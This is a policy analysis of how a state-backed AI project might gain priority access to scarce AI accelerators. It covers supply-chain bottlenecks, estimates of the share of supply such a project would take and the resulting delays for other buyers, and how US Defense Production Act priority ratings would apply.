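# Priority access to AI chips for a state-backed AI project

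## How AI chips are made and sold, and why a public project might want first call

Companies train and run advanced AI models on accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic this work requires. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known seller, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Demand for accelerators exceeds supply, and private buyers have already reserved most of the coming year's production. Priority access would put a state-backed project (an AI effort that one or more governments own, direct or mainly pay for) ahead of those buyers.

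If a government decided in December 2026 to buy several hundred thousand accelerators during 2027, some other buyer would have to wait, even if the government had the money. Nvidia's fiscal year 2028 covers nearly the same twelve months. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, executives said customers' forecasts pointed to sales roughly doubling that fiscal year, while supply allowed growth of about 70%. By November management had raised the supply figure to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). For every $100 of sales in fiscal 2027, then, customers wanted about $200 in fiscal 2028 and Nvidia can deliver about $175. The shortfall in chips is probably larger, because these figures are revenues and part of the growth comes from a price increase. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until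 the end of January 2028.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of accelerator Nvidia sells). Nvidia's engineers design it in the United States. The shortage is not in design, but the design determines early on which factories can make the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Its head, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. A government that wanted its own chip could save much of that time by designing for an existing process. Wei said in October that almost every AI company works with TSMC, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026), so the government would still have to wait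 alongside them for manufacturing capacity.

TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan. Vera Rubin uses its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, names that mark successive generations of manufacturing. TSMC is adding three 3-nanometre fabs (chip factories), one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and is converting older tools in the meantime. Little of this can help a buyer in 2027. Zhang's *台积电法说会* reports that the second Arizona fab should start production in the third quarter of that year, earlier than TSMC first planned, and that another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028. Using mid-2025 figures, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, and that a new fab takes four to five years. In July TSMC foresaw no bottleneck in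 its own building plans, but the problem is demand. Zheng reports that in October Wei called the gap between supply and demand still large and could not say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC built.

Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Memory looks like the tightest limit on supply in late 2026. When an analyst asked in August, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, declined to rank the constraints and said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. But on the same call Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further, and she forecast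 that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, the company's purchase commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory, which suggests that memory is hard to buy at short notice.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working unit. The dies sit side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, which sits on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects the package to the rest of the machine. TSMC does this with a process it calls CoWoS, and Nvidia also uses the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL. The wait for new substrate capacity alone is long, and Nvidia has reserved some that has not been built yet. In November 2026 it announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it sets aside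 for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full addition should be ready in the third quarter of 2028.

Foxconn of Taiwan and other manufacturers then build the packages into servers and racks. This stage is fairly quick, and so is switching the machines on. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. Data centres take far longer to build. Huang said that the land, power and shell are often two or three years out, and Epoch AI gives one to two years for an ordinary large site and up to three for the largest. A government with priority access to chips but no powered building could receive the racks and be unable to run them.

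All of these inputs are complements. An accelerator takes a fixed amount of each, so output in any period cannot exceed what the scarcest input supports:

finished accelerators ≤ min(chips from wafers, sets of memory, substrates, packaging slots)

If, hypothetically, the available wafers would yield 1.2 million accelerators, packaging plants could handle 1.1 million, and there was enough memory for 1 million, the industry would ship 1 million. A priority claim on wafers would not raise that total, and a buyer who held one without a matching claim on memory would get processors that cannot work. A public project therefore needs claims on wafers, packaging and memory together, or high priority with a company such as Nvidia that has already secured all three.

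### How suppliers ration

Most rationing happens in planning meetings and long contracts, well before production. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with their customers, mainly the big cloud companies. Wei said this gives it a good view of their product and production plans several years ahead. TSMC has capacity ready for buyers whose forecasts went into that plan, so a buyer who comes later has to hope that someone cancels.

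Nvidia does the same with both its suppliers and its customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its commitments had reached $390 billion by November, or $540 billion including pledges to customers. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes the smaller sum as supply commitments. Some of the agreements run to the end of the decade. Among customers, every major cloud company and server maker had ordered Vera Rubin by the month production shipments began. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is taking 2 million more GPUs over the eight quarters to mid-2028. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, with deployments through 2030.

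Paying early can help a buyer, and many capacity reservations (contracts that secure future factory output for one customer) require it. At the top of the market, though, paying in advance seems to matter less than size and credit. Nvidia told investors in August that it was taking longer to collect payment because it had granted extended terms to certain investment-grade customers on large purchases. It has also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, the private companies that train the most capable models, and it expects labs that rely on its financial backing to bring in roughly a quarter of its business next year. Owning part of these customers gives Nvidia a reason to keep supplying them beyond any contract.

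A government's money may not buy early delivery of AI chips. In most markets, a higher bid works partly by increasing supply, but it can add few AI chips within a year because the plants that will run in 2027 are already running or under construction. The government would have to persuade a supplier to delay an existing customer's order, and the supplier would still have to deal with that customer afterwards. Some of Nvidia's largest buyers are designing their own chips and might switch to them faster if deliveries slipped. A government programme may also be a less lasting customer, because it could lose its funding in the next budget.

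Nvidia expects a 4.25-gigawatt campus for OpenAI to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or some 350,000 per gigawatt, and it takes in about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. An order for several hundred thousand accelerators would therefore be large enough, by Epoch AI's estimate, to require a fab upgrade, with a wait of about two years instead of six months. Epoch AI meant this as a rough guide for a single lab's spending, and the market has grown a good deal since, so the threshold has probably risen. Still, the estimate suggests that a buyer with money can get chips for 2029 much more easily than for 2027.

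Even very rich newcomers end up negotiating with the incumbents. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip-making project, Terafab. On an October earnings call, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that the company was discussing cooperation with Terafab and that TSMC had to operate the factory, whatever form the cooperation took. Supply chain sources took the call as a sign that TSMC was becoming more explicit about its bargaining power, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

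A government might still be able to pay a cloud company to give up its delivery slot, but the price would be steep. Huang said in August that he had heard of data centres earning back their cost in less than a year. He sells the chips, so he has a reason to quote a favourable figure, but if it is roughly right, a fair payment for a year's delay could approach the cost of the data centre.

### The proposals

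Two documents from 2024 brought the idea of public priority into policy debate. One of them, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., 2024), argued that governments can steer AI by deciding who gets computing power. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a state can count them, withhold them or direct them towards uses it favours.

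States do withhold chips from some buyers. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 accelerators sold to customers based in China under US government licences made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and the company leaves China out of its forecasts for such sales. Examples of states directing chips towards a favoured project are harder to find. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for sales to governments and national champions, which buy mostly through regional cloud companies and wait in the same queue as other commercial customers. That business more than tripled in a year, and it includes an agreement with Noetra, which Nvidia calls Japan's national AI company.

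The other document, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), is more specific. The commission, which advises Congress, voted unanimously for the report. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In particular, the commission recommends that Congress provide authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommends that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two levels at which the US government can rank orders ahead of ordinary commercial ones.

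That wording does not make clear which buyers would get priority over which others. If the rating covered accelerators for any American AI company, it would put AI chips ahead of chips for phones and cars but leave the order among AI buyers unchanged. The gain would be modest, because AI buyers already mostly outcompete phone and car makers for chip production. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones. If the rating covered only orders for the public programme, it would put that programme ahead of the private labs, some of which the Commission apparently meant to hire as contractors. The stated purpose, that "this project receives national priority", fits the narrower reading better.

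Two years on, the recommendation appears to have had little effect on the commercial queue. When analysts asked Nvidia's executives in August 2026 what kept the company from meeting all of its customers' demand, the executives cited memory, suppliers working at full capacity and the time it takes to prepare sites, and nobody mentioned government orders with priority. Public support has had a more visible effect on where factories are built. When TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona in July, it credited its leading US customers and federal, state and city governments, though Wei added that the schedule would depend on the market.

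### What a state could ask for

Chip priority can apply to new chips, factory capacity or chips already in service, and the three differ in how soon they help and who pays for them.

New chips are finished accelerators from the coming year's output. A state with first call on them doesn't have to design a chip or make separate deals for memory and packaging, because Nvidia or another seller has already done so. The chips could arrive within months if the site is ready. Total output stays the same, so each chip that goes to the project delays a delivery to a cloud company or lab.

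Factory capacity means wafers, memory and packaging slots in some future period. Reserving it suits a state that wants its own chip or is willing to pay to expand total capacity. This is slow, for the reasons above, and the state has to secure matching amounts of every input. Most of the factories are also in Taiwan and South Korea, where American and European government orders don't apply.

In principle, a government could immediately use chips already running in data centres. Small users rent them every day, and Epoch AI put the wait for up to a few thousand GPUs at close to zero. At the scale of a national project, there seem to be no idle machines to rent. Nvidia says its equipment is fully in use in every cloud it serves. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cloud industry's backlog of more than $2 trillion in signed business makes the claim believable. Nvidia also tells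 investors that other customers can take over a lab's hardware if the lab fails to pay, and a government could take it over just as easily. But losing installed chips would disrupt a lab more than losing a place in next year's deliveries, because it would have to stop training runs or turn away users that same day instead of continuing to work with the chips it has.

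## How much of the supply a project would take, and what would remain

The commission that advised Congress in 2024 asked for a programme like the Manhattan Project. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what budget that comparison implies and how many chips it would buy. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

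Berg and Ho assumed that the US government starts the project, that the project pools most of the country's private AI hardware, and that neither money nor political support runs short. At Apollo's level it spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, which is what Nvidia's H100 chip offers at 16-bit precision, and in each later year it buys 30% more. The whole fleet then works on a single training run for 100 days, at 40% of its peak speed and in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the number of operations. Multiplied together, these give the size of the run:

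0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They also made an estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales. On that trend, US spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year and buy a total of about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. (One H100-equivalent is hardware with the same peak 8-bit speed as one H100.) They calculated that those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that of the largest training run to mid-2025.

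The Apollo-sized project in this scenario would take $230 billion of the $244 billion in AI hardware that American buyers were going to get anyway. Berg and Ho think the full project would bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years, and that pooling existing resources alone would bring it forward by about one. They say the estimate may be too high because a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, the project's own demand would raise prices, and developers need time for trial runs before attempting a much larger one.

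### The budget against private spending

Private spending has since grown well past both historical benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan-sized budget would be about 12% of that. The Apollo-sized budget, which would have taken nearly the whole supply in the 2025 scenario, would now take about 24%.

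The percentages depend on which total is used. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The two budgets are only 8% and 16% of the 2027 figure, but four of the nine companies are Chinese, and an American project could hardly redirect their spending. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The budgets are about 17% and 33% of that amount.

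Hardware sales are a more direct comparison than capital spending, which also pays for buildings. TrendForce expects AI server sales of nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). If 80% of each budget went to hardware, the smaller budget would buy about 11% of those servers by value, and the larger about 21%.

Counting chips gives a somewhat higher figure. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the latest rate Epoch AI has measured, they will reach about 80 million in 2027. The 27 million in Berg and Ho's scenario would be about a third of that year's sales, or a little under a quarter of sales in 2026 and 2027 combined.

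So 12% and 25% are reasonable round figures for the two historical scales. Taking half of the supply would require a commitment of about $750 billion in 2027, or roughly 2.5% of US GDP, which is three times Apollo's peak share. A $40 billion order for 350,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would be only about 4% of expected server sales.

### Who uses the chips now

Taking a quarter of world supply could mean taking a much larger or smaller share of what the frontier labs receive. Ownership figures are a poor guide to that share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and about half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business.

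Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use instead of ownership, covering research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds comparable figures for a year earlier. In millions of H100-equivalents, the median estimates are:

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
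|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total of the medians | 1.47 | 6.13 | |

The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't publish how they divide chips between the labs and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

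In May, Epoch AI judged that these five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone at 10% to 15%. The September estimates broadly agree, but the labs' share depends on how quickly buyers install chips. If installation takes one quarter, the labs had 38% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, or just over half of about 12 million if it takes two. The rest goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

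A project with first call on new chips would draw on a supply of which the labs get a larger share than they have of the existing stock. The labs' compute grew by about 4.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year. If the number of running chips also tripled, about 10.7 million H100-equivalents came online, and the labs took 44% of them, or 58% on the slower installation schedule.

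That share has probably risen since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. To illustrate how fast the two companies' share could grow, Epoch AI supposes that they hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would then hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

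### Who bears the cut

Suppose the labs receive a fraction f of new supply and the project takes a share s of it. If all buyers lose in proportion, the labs lose a share s of their new chips. If the whole cut falls on the labs, they lose s/f. If other users absorb all of it, the labs lose nothing, though this is possible only while s is no more than 1 − f. With f at 44%, the labs' loss of new chips would be:

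| Project's share of new supply | Other users bear it all | All buyers lose in proportion | Labs bear it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0% | 12% | 27% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom right-hand case, the labs' chips are not enough, and other users have to give up a further 6% of world supply. As f rises, the range of possible losses for the labs narrows. If the labs came to receive 70% of new chips, a project that took a quarter of supply could take at most 36% of the labs' chips. But a project that took half would take at least 29% of them, because the other users' 30% of supply would not be enough to meet its needs.

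A cut would be far more severe if it fell on one company. OpenAI added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or roughly 13% of all the capacity that came online. If a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project had taken its 12% of that new capacity entirely from OpenAI, the company would have kept almost none of what it added that year.

The division would depend partly on the cloud companies. When a cloud company receives fewer chips than it expected, it can ration its own projects, the labs that rent from it, or its smaller customers. Google, for example, could protect DeepMind's supply by renting out fewer chips to customers such as Anthropic. Labs with enough money can also pass the shortage on by outbidding others for chips already in use. Anthropic did something like this in May 2026, when it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for a whole data centre and part of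 another. But long contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, and both the project and the labs would want the newest chips. The labs would probably bear more than their proportional share of the cut, but not all of it.

The effect on each AI company would also depend on whose chips the project takes. About three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively in 2025. Amazon's Trainium chips made up perhaps half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power. Priority over Nvidia's output alone would hurt OpenAI and SpaceXAI much more than DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of total capacity. If its share of new chips is similar, a project that took a quarter of world supply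 from Nvidia alone would leave Nvidia's other customers with about 40% less.

### How long everyone else would wait

Because chip output is growing so quickly, buyers who lose a share of it are in roughly the position they would have been in some months earlier. The length of that delay follows from the growth rate. Let yearly output, measured in computing capacity, grow by a factor g, so that output at time t is proportional to gᵗ. A project that takes a share s leaves the others with (1 − s)gᵗ. Without the project they would have received that amount at an earlier time, t − d, so:

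(1 − s) × gᵗ = gᵗ⁻ᵈ

Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

In an older estimate, Epoch AI put the growth of Nvidia's total installed computing power at about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a project that takes a quarter of output sets other buyers back about 4 months in new chips, and one that takes half sets them back about 10 months.

The newest measurement, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, covers all the main chip designers. It shows that the computing capacity of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, the delays for other buyers fall to 3.8 months if the project takes a quarter of output and 9.1 months if it takes half. Taking half always causes a delay of exactly one doubling time, because the remaining supply must double to make up the loss. Epoch AI saw some signs that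 growth was slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Chips from earlier years keep working, so the setback in installed capacity is smaller. Under steady growth, a fraction 1 − 1/g of the chips in use at the end of a year arrived during that year, or 60% when g is 2.5. After one year of diversion the other users have 1 − s(1 − 1/g) of the stock they would otherwise have had, and their delay is:

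d = ln(1/(1 − s(1 − 1/g))) / ln(g)

In months, the two formulas give:

| Project's share | New chips, g = 2.3 | New chips, g = 2.5 | Installed stock after one year, g = 2.3 | Installed stock after one year, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

If the project keeps its priority for a second year, the delays in installed stock grow to about 3 months if it takes a quarter of supply and 7 months if it takes half. If it gives up its priority after one year, those delays shrink over the following year to less than 1 month and less than 2 months, respectively, because the new chips soon far outnumber the missing ones. The 350,000-GPU order, at about 4% of supply, would delay new chips for other buyers by two or three weeks if they all shared the loss.

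The labs would wait longer if they bore the whole cut. If a project took a quarter of supply, they would then lose 57% of their new chips, an 11-month delay at the industry's growth rate. But the five labs' compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and at that rate the delay is closer to 7 months. If the diversion lasted a year, their installed compute would a little more than double instead of quadrupling, and they would end the year about 5 months behind where they would otherwise have been.

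All these delays are short because growth is fast, but growth may slow. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have improved by about 30% a year in computing power per dollar. TrendForce expects cloud spending to rise 60% in 2027. Together, these figures give a g of about 2.1 and delays in new chips of roughly 5 and 11 months. Some of the extra spending will go on higher component prices, so the actual g could be lower.

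Growth could slow much more if the money runs short. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has been rising about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. Epoch AI calculated that on these trends spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow, but if their spending could grow only as fast as their cash flow, g would be about 1.6. Losing a quarter of output would then delay buyers by 7 months, and losing half would delay them by 18. If spending stayed flat and the only gains came from better chips, g would be 1.3 and the delays would be about 13 months and more than two and a half years. The same public project would therefore harm other buyers much more in a stagnant market than in the current boom.

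### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The formulas assume that total output would be the same with or without the project. But a large public order might pay for factories that would not otherwise open. Other buyers would then lose only the difference between what the project took and what it added. If it took 25% of the original output but raised output by 10%, they would lose 15%, and their delay in new chips would fall from about 4 months to 2. Factories take too long to build for this to help much in 2027. In the short run, extra demand mostly raises prices. Epoch AI reports, for example, that the hourly price of using a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

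They also assume that every missing chip would have been running, which requires power. A buyer whose data centre is unfinished loses nothing when its chips arrive late. Berg and Ho calculate that their 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average electricity use. They think the United States could supply this much, since power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. But they add that much of this new capacity is meant for data centres anyway, so the project might take both chips and electricity from the same companies.

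Differences between chips could make the true delay longer. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, but memory and the links between chips also affect how well a machine runs a model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A project with priority access would presumably ask for the newest chips, so it could take a quarter of the year's arithmetic capacity but a larger share of its capacity for running agents. If the project took all the early production of a new generation, no one else could get those chips until its order was filled, even if its share of the year's total output was small.

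## Priority ratings under the US Defense Production Act

The DX rating the commission proposed comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Title I lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of a supplier's other business. A federal agency does this by marking a purchase with a priority rating, making it a rated order. The supplier must accept the order, with limited exceptions, and must delay unrated orders if it can't otherwise deliver on time. The Commerce Department runs the scheme for industrial goods, including chips, and the Defense Department uses it routinely.

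Suppose a federal AI project orders 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs from Nvidia, with 25,000 to arrive in each quarter of 2027. Based on Nvidia's figures for revenue and chips per gigawatt, the order would cost about $11 billion. It would fill nearly 1,400 racks, draw just under 0.3 gigawatts and account for about 1.2% of expected AI server sales that year. If all other buyers shared the delay, their deliveries would arrive about five days late.

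### Whether an AI project counts as national defence

An agency can rate an order only for an approved programme. The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must have determined in writing that the programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the scheme, defines national defence in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) as military and energy production or construction, homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign countries and any directly related activity. Emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure also count. The definition doesn't mention AI, but most of its categories describe purposes rather than technologies, so whether an AI project falls within it depends on what the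 project is for.

A military project would have little trouble qualifying for a priority rating. The list of approved programmes includes the Defense Department's electronic and communications equipment (coded A7) and its miscellaneous needs (C9). If the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories ran the project, the entries for atomic energy might cover it. The secretary of homeland security can approve programmes outside the fields of the defense and energy secretaries, and the Department of Homeland Security's existing entries include intelligence and warning systems and critical infrastructure.

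The commission's proposal is a harder case, because it describes a race to AGI, a technology with mostly civilian uses. Its supporters could argue that AGI would matter so much to the armed forces that building it is directly related to military production. Section 101, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, supports them because the president need only deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and courts tend to defer to presidents on such judgements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of the Act's scope.

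An AI project would probably qualify if the armed forces, an intelligence agency or the weapons laboratories were going to use its models. A programme meant mainly to speed up science or economic growth would have a much weaker case.

### Placing the order

Commerce has given five agencies the power to rate orders for approved programmes: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the whole government. A new AI agency would have to place rated orders through one of them or ask Commerce for its own authority.

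Under the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the scheme's detailed rules, a private lab hired to run the project could rate orders only if it had a rated contract from the government or explicit permission. With a rated contract, the lab would have to use the same rating to buy whatever the contract required. It could also add the rating to an order it had already placed with Nvidia, and Nvidia would have to give that order preference from the day it received the change. The government could therefore speed up frontier labs' existing orders by hiring those labs. The rating would cover only chips for the public project, so the lab's commercial orders would stay in the ordinary queue.

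The purchase order must carry the rating (DO-A7, for example), an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules. It also needs specific delivery dates, and the rules expressly exclude "as soon as possible". An agency may not use a rating to get goods earlier or in larger quantities than it needs. Each quarterly batch of 25,000 GPUs would draw about 70 megawatts, so a project without a powered building could not properly demand the first batch in March. Commerce's scheme does not cover electricity, over which the Energy Department has separate authority. However, the project could use ratings for transformers and other equipment that would become part of its data centre, if the construction contract was rated.

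### Choosing between DO and DX

The rating can be at either of two levels:

| | DO | DX |
|---|---|---|
| Takes preference over | Unrated orders | DO orders and unrated orders |
| Supplier must answer within | 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Supplier must refuse a delivery date that would interfere with | DO and DX orders it has already accepted | DX orders it has already accepted |

If two rated orders at the same level conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. If the delivery dates are the same, it fills the one it received first.

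A DX rating might add little to a DO rating for this order. The cloud companies and labs ahead of the project in Nvidia's queue are commercial buyers, and a DO rating already outranks unrated commercial orders. DX would matter if the project were competing with other defence orders, perhaps for components that missile or radar makers also need. The project would then delay DO-rated military equipment, which the Defense Department might not welcome.

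Read broadly, the commission's proposal would give DX ratings to every American AI company's chip orders. The public project could then end up behind the labs again, because dates settle conflicts between equal ratings and the labs ordered long ago. The project would do better with a plain DO rating that no other AI buyer had.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia would have to say within 15 working days whether it accepted a DO order. Under the rules, existing reservations by customers with unrated orders would not be a sufficient reason to reject it. If Nvidia couldn't physically supply 25,000 GPUs by the requested date, it would have to reject that date and offer the earliest one it could meet.

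Nvidia could also refuse the order if the buyer wouldn't meet its regular terms of sale. The rating wouldn't get the project a discount, but Nvidia couldn't charge it more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. Suppliers can also refuse orders for things they don't sell. If Nvidia sold complete racks only through server makers, for instance, it could refuse a direct order for them, but the agency could order from an American server maker, which would pass the rating on to Nvidia when ordering the GPUs.

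Another exception could matter for Google's TPUs. A company may refuse a rated order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold in those two years or the same share of its production, whichever is greater. A tech company that designs chips for itself is therefore partly protected from rated orders, but loses some of that protection when it starts selling the chips. The rule might discourage such a company from selling, though the commercial reasons to sell are probably much stronger.

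Once Nvidia had accepted a rated order, it would have to change its schedule only as far as necessary to meet its delivery dates. If production ran far enough ahead of plan to supply everyone, no other customer would have to wait. Otherwise Nvidia would have to delay unrated orders, even if this meant diverting finished systems that were ready to ship to other customers.

When a government-rated order displaces others, the rules let Nvidia decide which unrated customers wait. It could spread the loss across many customers or take all 25,000 GPUs in a quarter from one. Amazon's cloud business is due to receive an average of 250,000 a quarter, so taking them all from Amazon would cut its deliveries by a tenth. Nvidia would presumably protect the customers it valued most, including labs in which it has invested.

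If deliveries still slipped, the project could ask Commerce for special priorities assistance. Officials might help it find another supplier or negotiate a settlement with Nvidia. Commerce can also issue a directive, an order to a particular company that can take preference even over DX orders. A company that thinks the rules are causing it exceptional hardship can ask Commerce for an exception. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, and the company then has 45 days to appeal a refusal.

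### Passing the rating to suppliers

Nvidia doesn't make its own chips, so it would need to place rated orders of its own. The rules require each company in the chain to pass the rating on to its suppliers. In an example from the rules, a company with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must order the semiconductors for it under DO-A3. Nvidia would likewise order wafers, memory, substrates and packaging under DO-A7, and its suppliers would use the same rating for their own orders.

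In principle, a single priority rating solves the problem of complementary inputs because it covers everything the finished accelerator needs. But most of the suppliers' factories are outside the United States, where priority ratings have no legal force.

The rating would still be worth having because Nvidia, as an American company, would have to serve the project first from the supplies it receives. Nvidia already holds large commitments for all the inputs, and it would receive memory and finished chips under those contracts whether or not its foreign suppliers honoured the rating. Priority at Nvidia is probably enough for an order that takes around 1% of the market. The project's position is weaker if it wants more than Nvidia is due to receive, or wants a chip of its own design.

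Nvidia would also have to use components from its stock if it couldn't buy new ones in time. It could replace them through a rated order placed within 90 days, but that order could carry only a DO rating, even if the original order was DX.

Ratings help much less with expanding production, because a supplier can't automatically use one to buy production equipment or enlarge a plant. It needs specific authority from Commerce or one of the five agencies. A memory maker with a rated order from Nvidia could get priority for the materials that go into the memory, but it would need that authority to get priority for machines to make more. Title III, another part of the Act, covers financing for new capacity.

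### Chips already in data centres

A rating can divert a chip until the supplier delivers it, but it doesn't let the government take the chip afterwards. Title II of the original Act let the president requisition materials and property, but Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). A rated order is a purchase from a supplier, so OpenAI or Meta could refuse to sell its installed GPUs on the ground that it doesn't sell them.

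The government might be able to order computing time instead. The scheme covers services as well as goods, and its definition of services includes work needed to use an industrial resource. An agency could place a rated order with Amazon or Microsoft for the use of 100,000 GPUs. These companies already rent out GPUs as part of their ordinary business, so they would find it hard to argue that they don't supply the service. If they had no spare machines, they might have to take some away from customers without rated orders.

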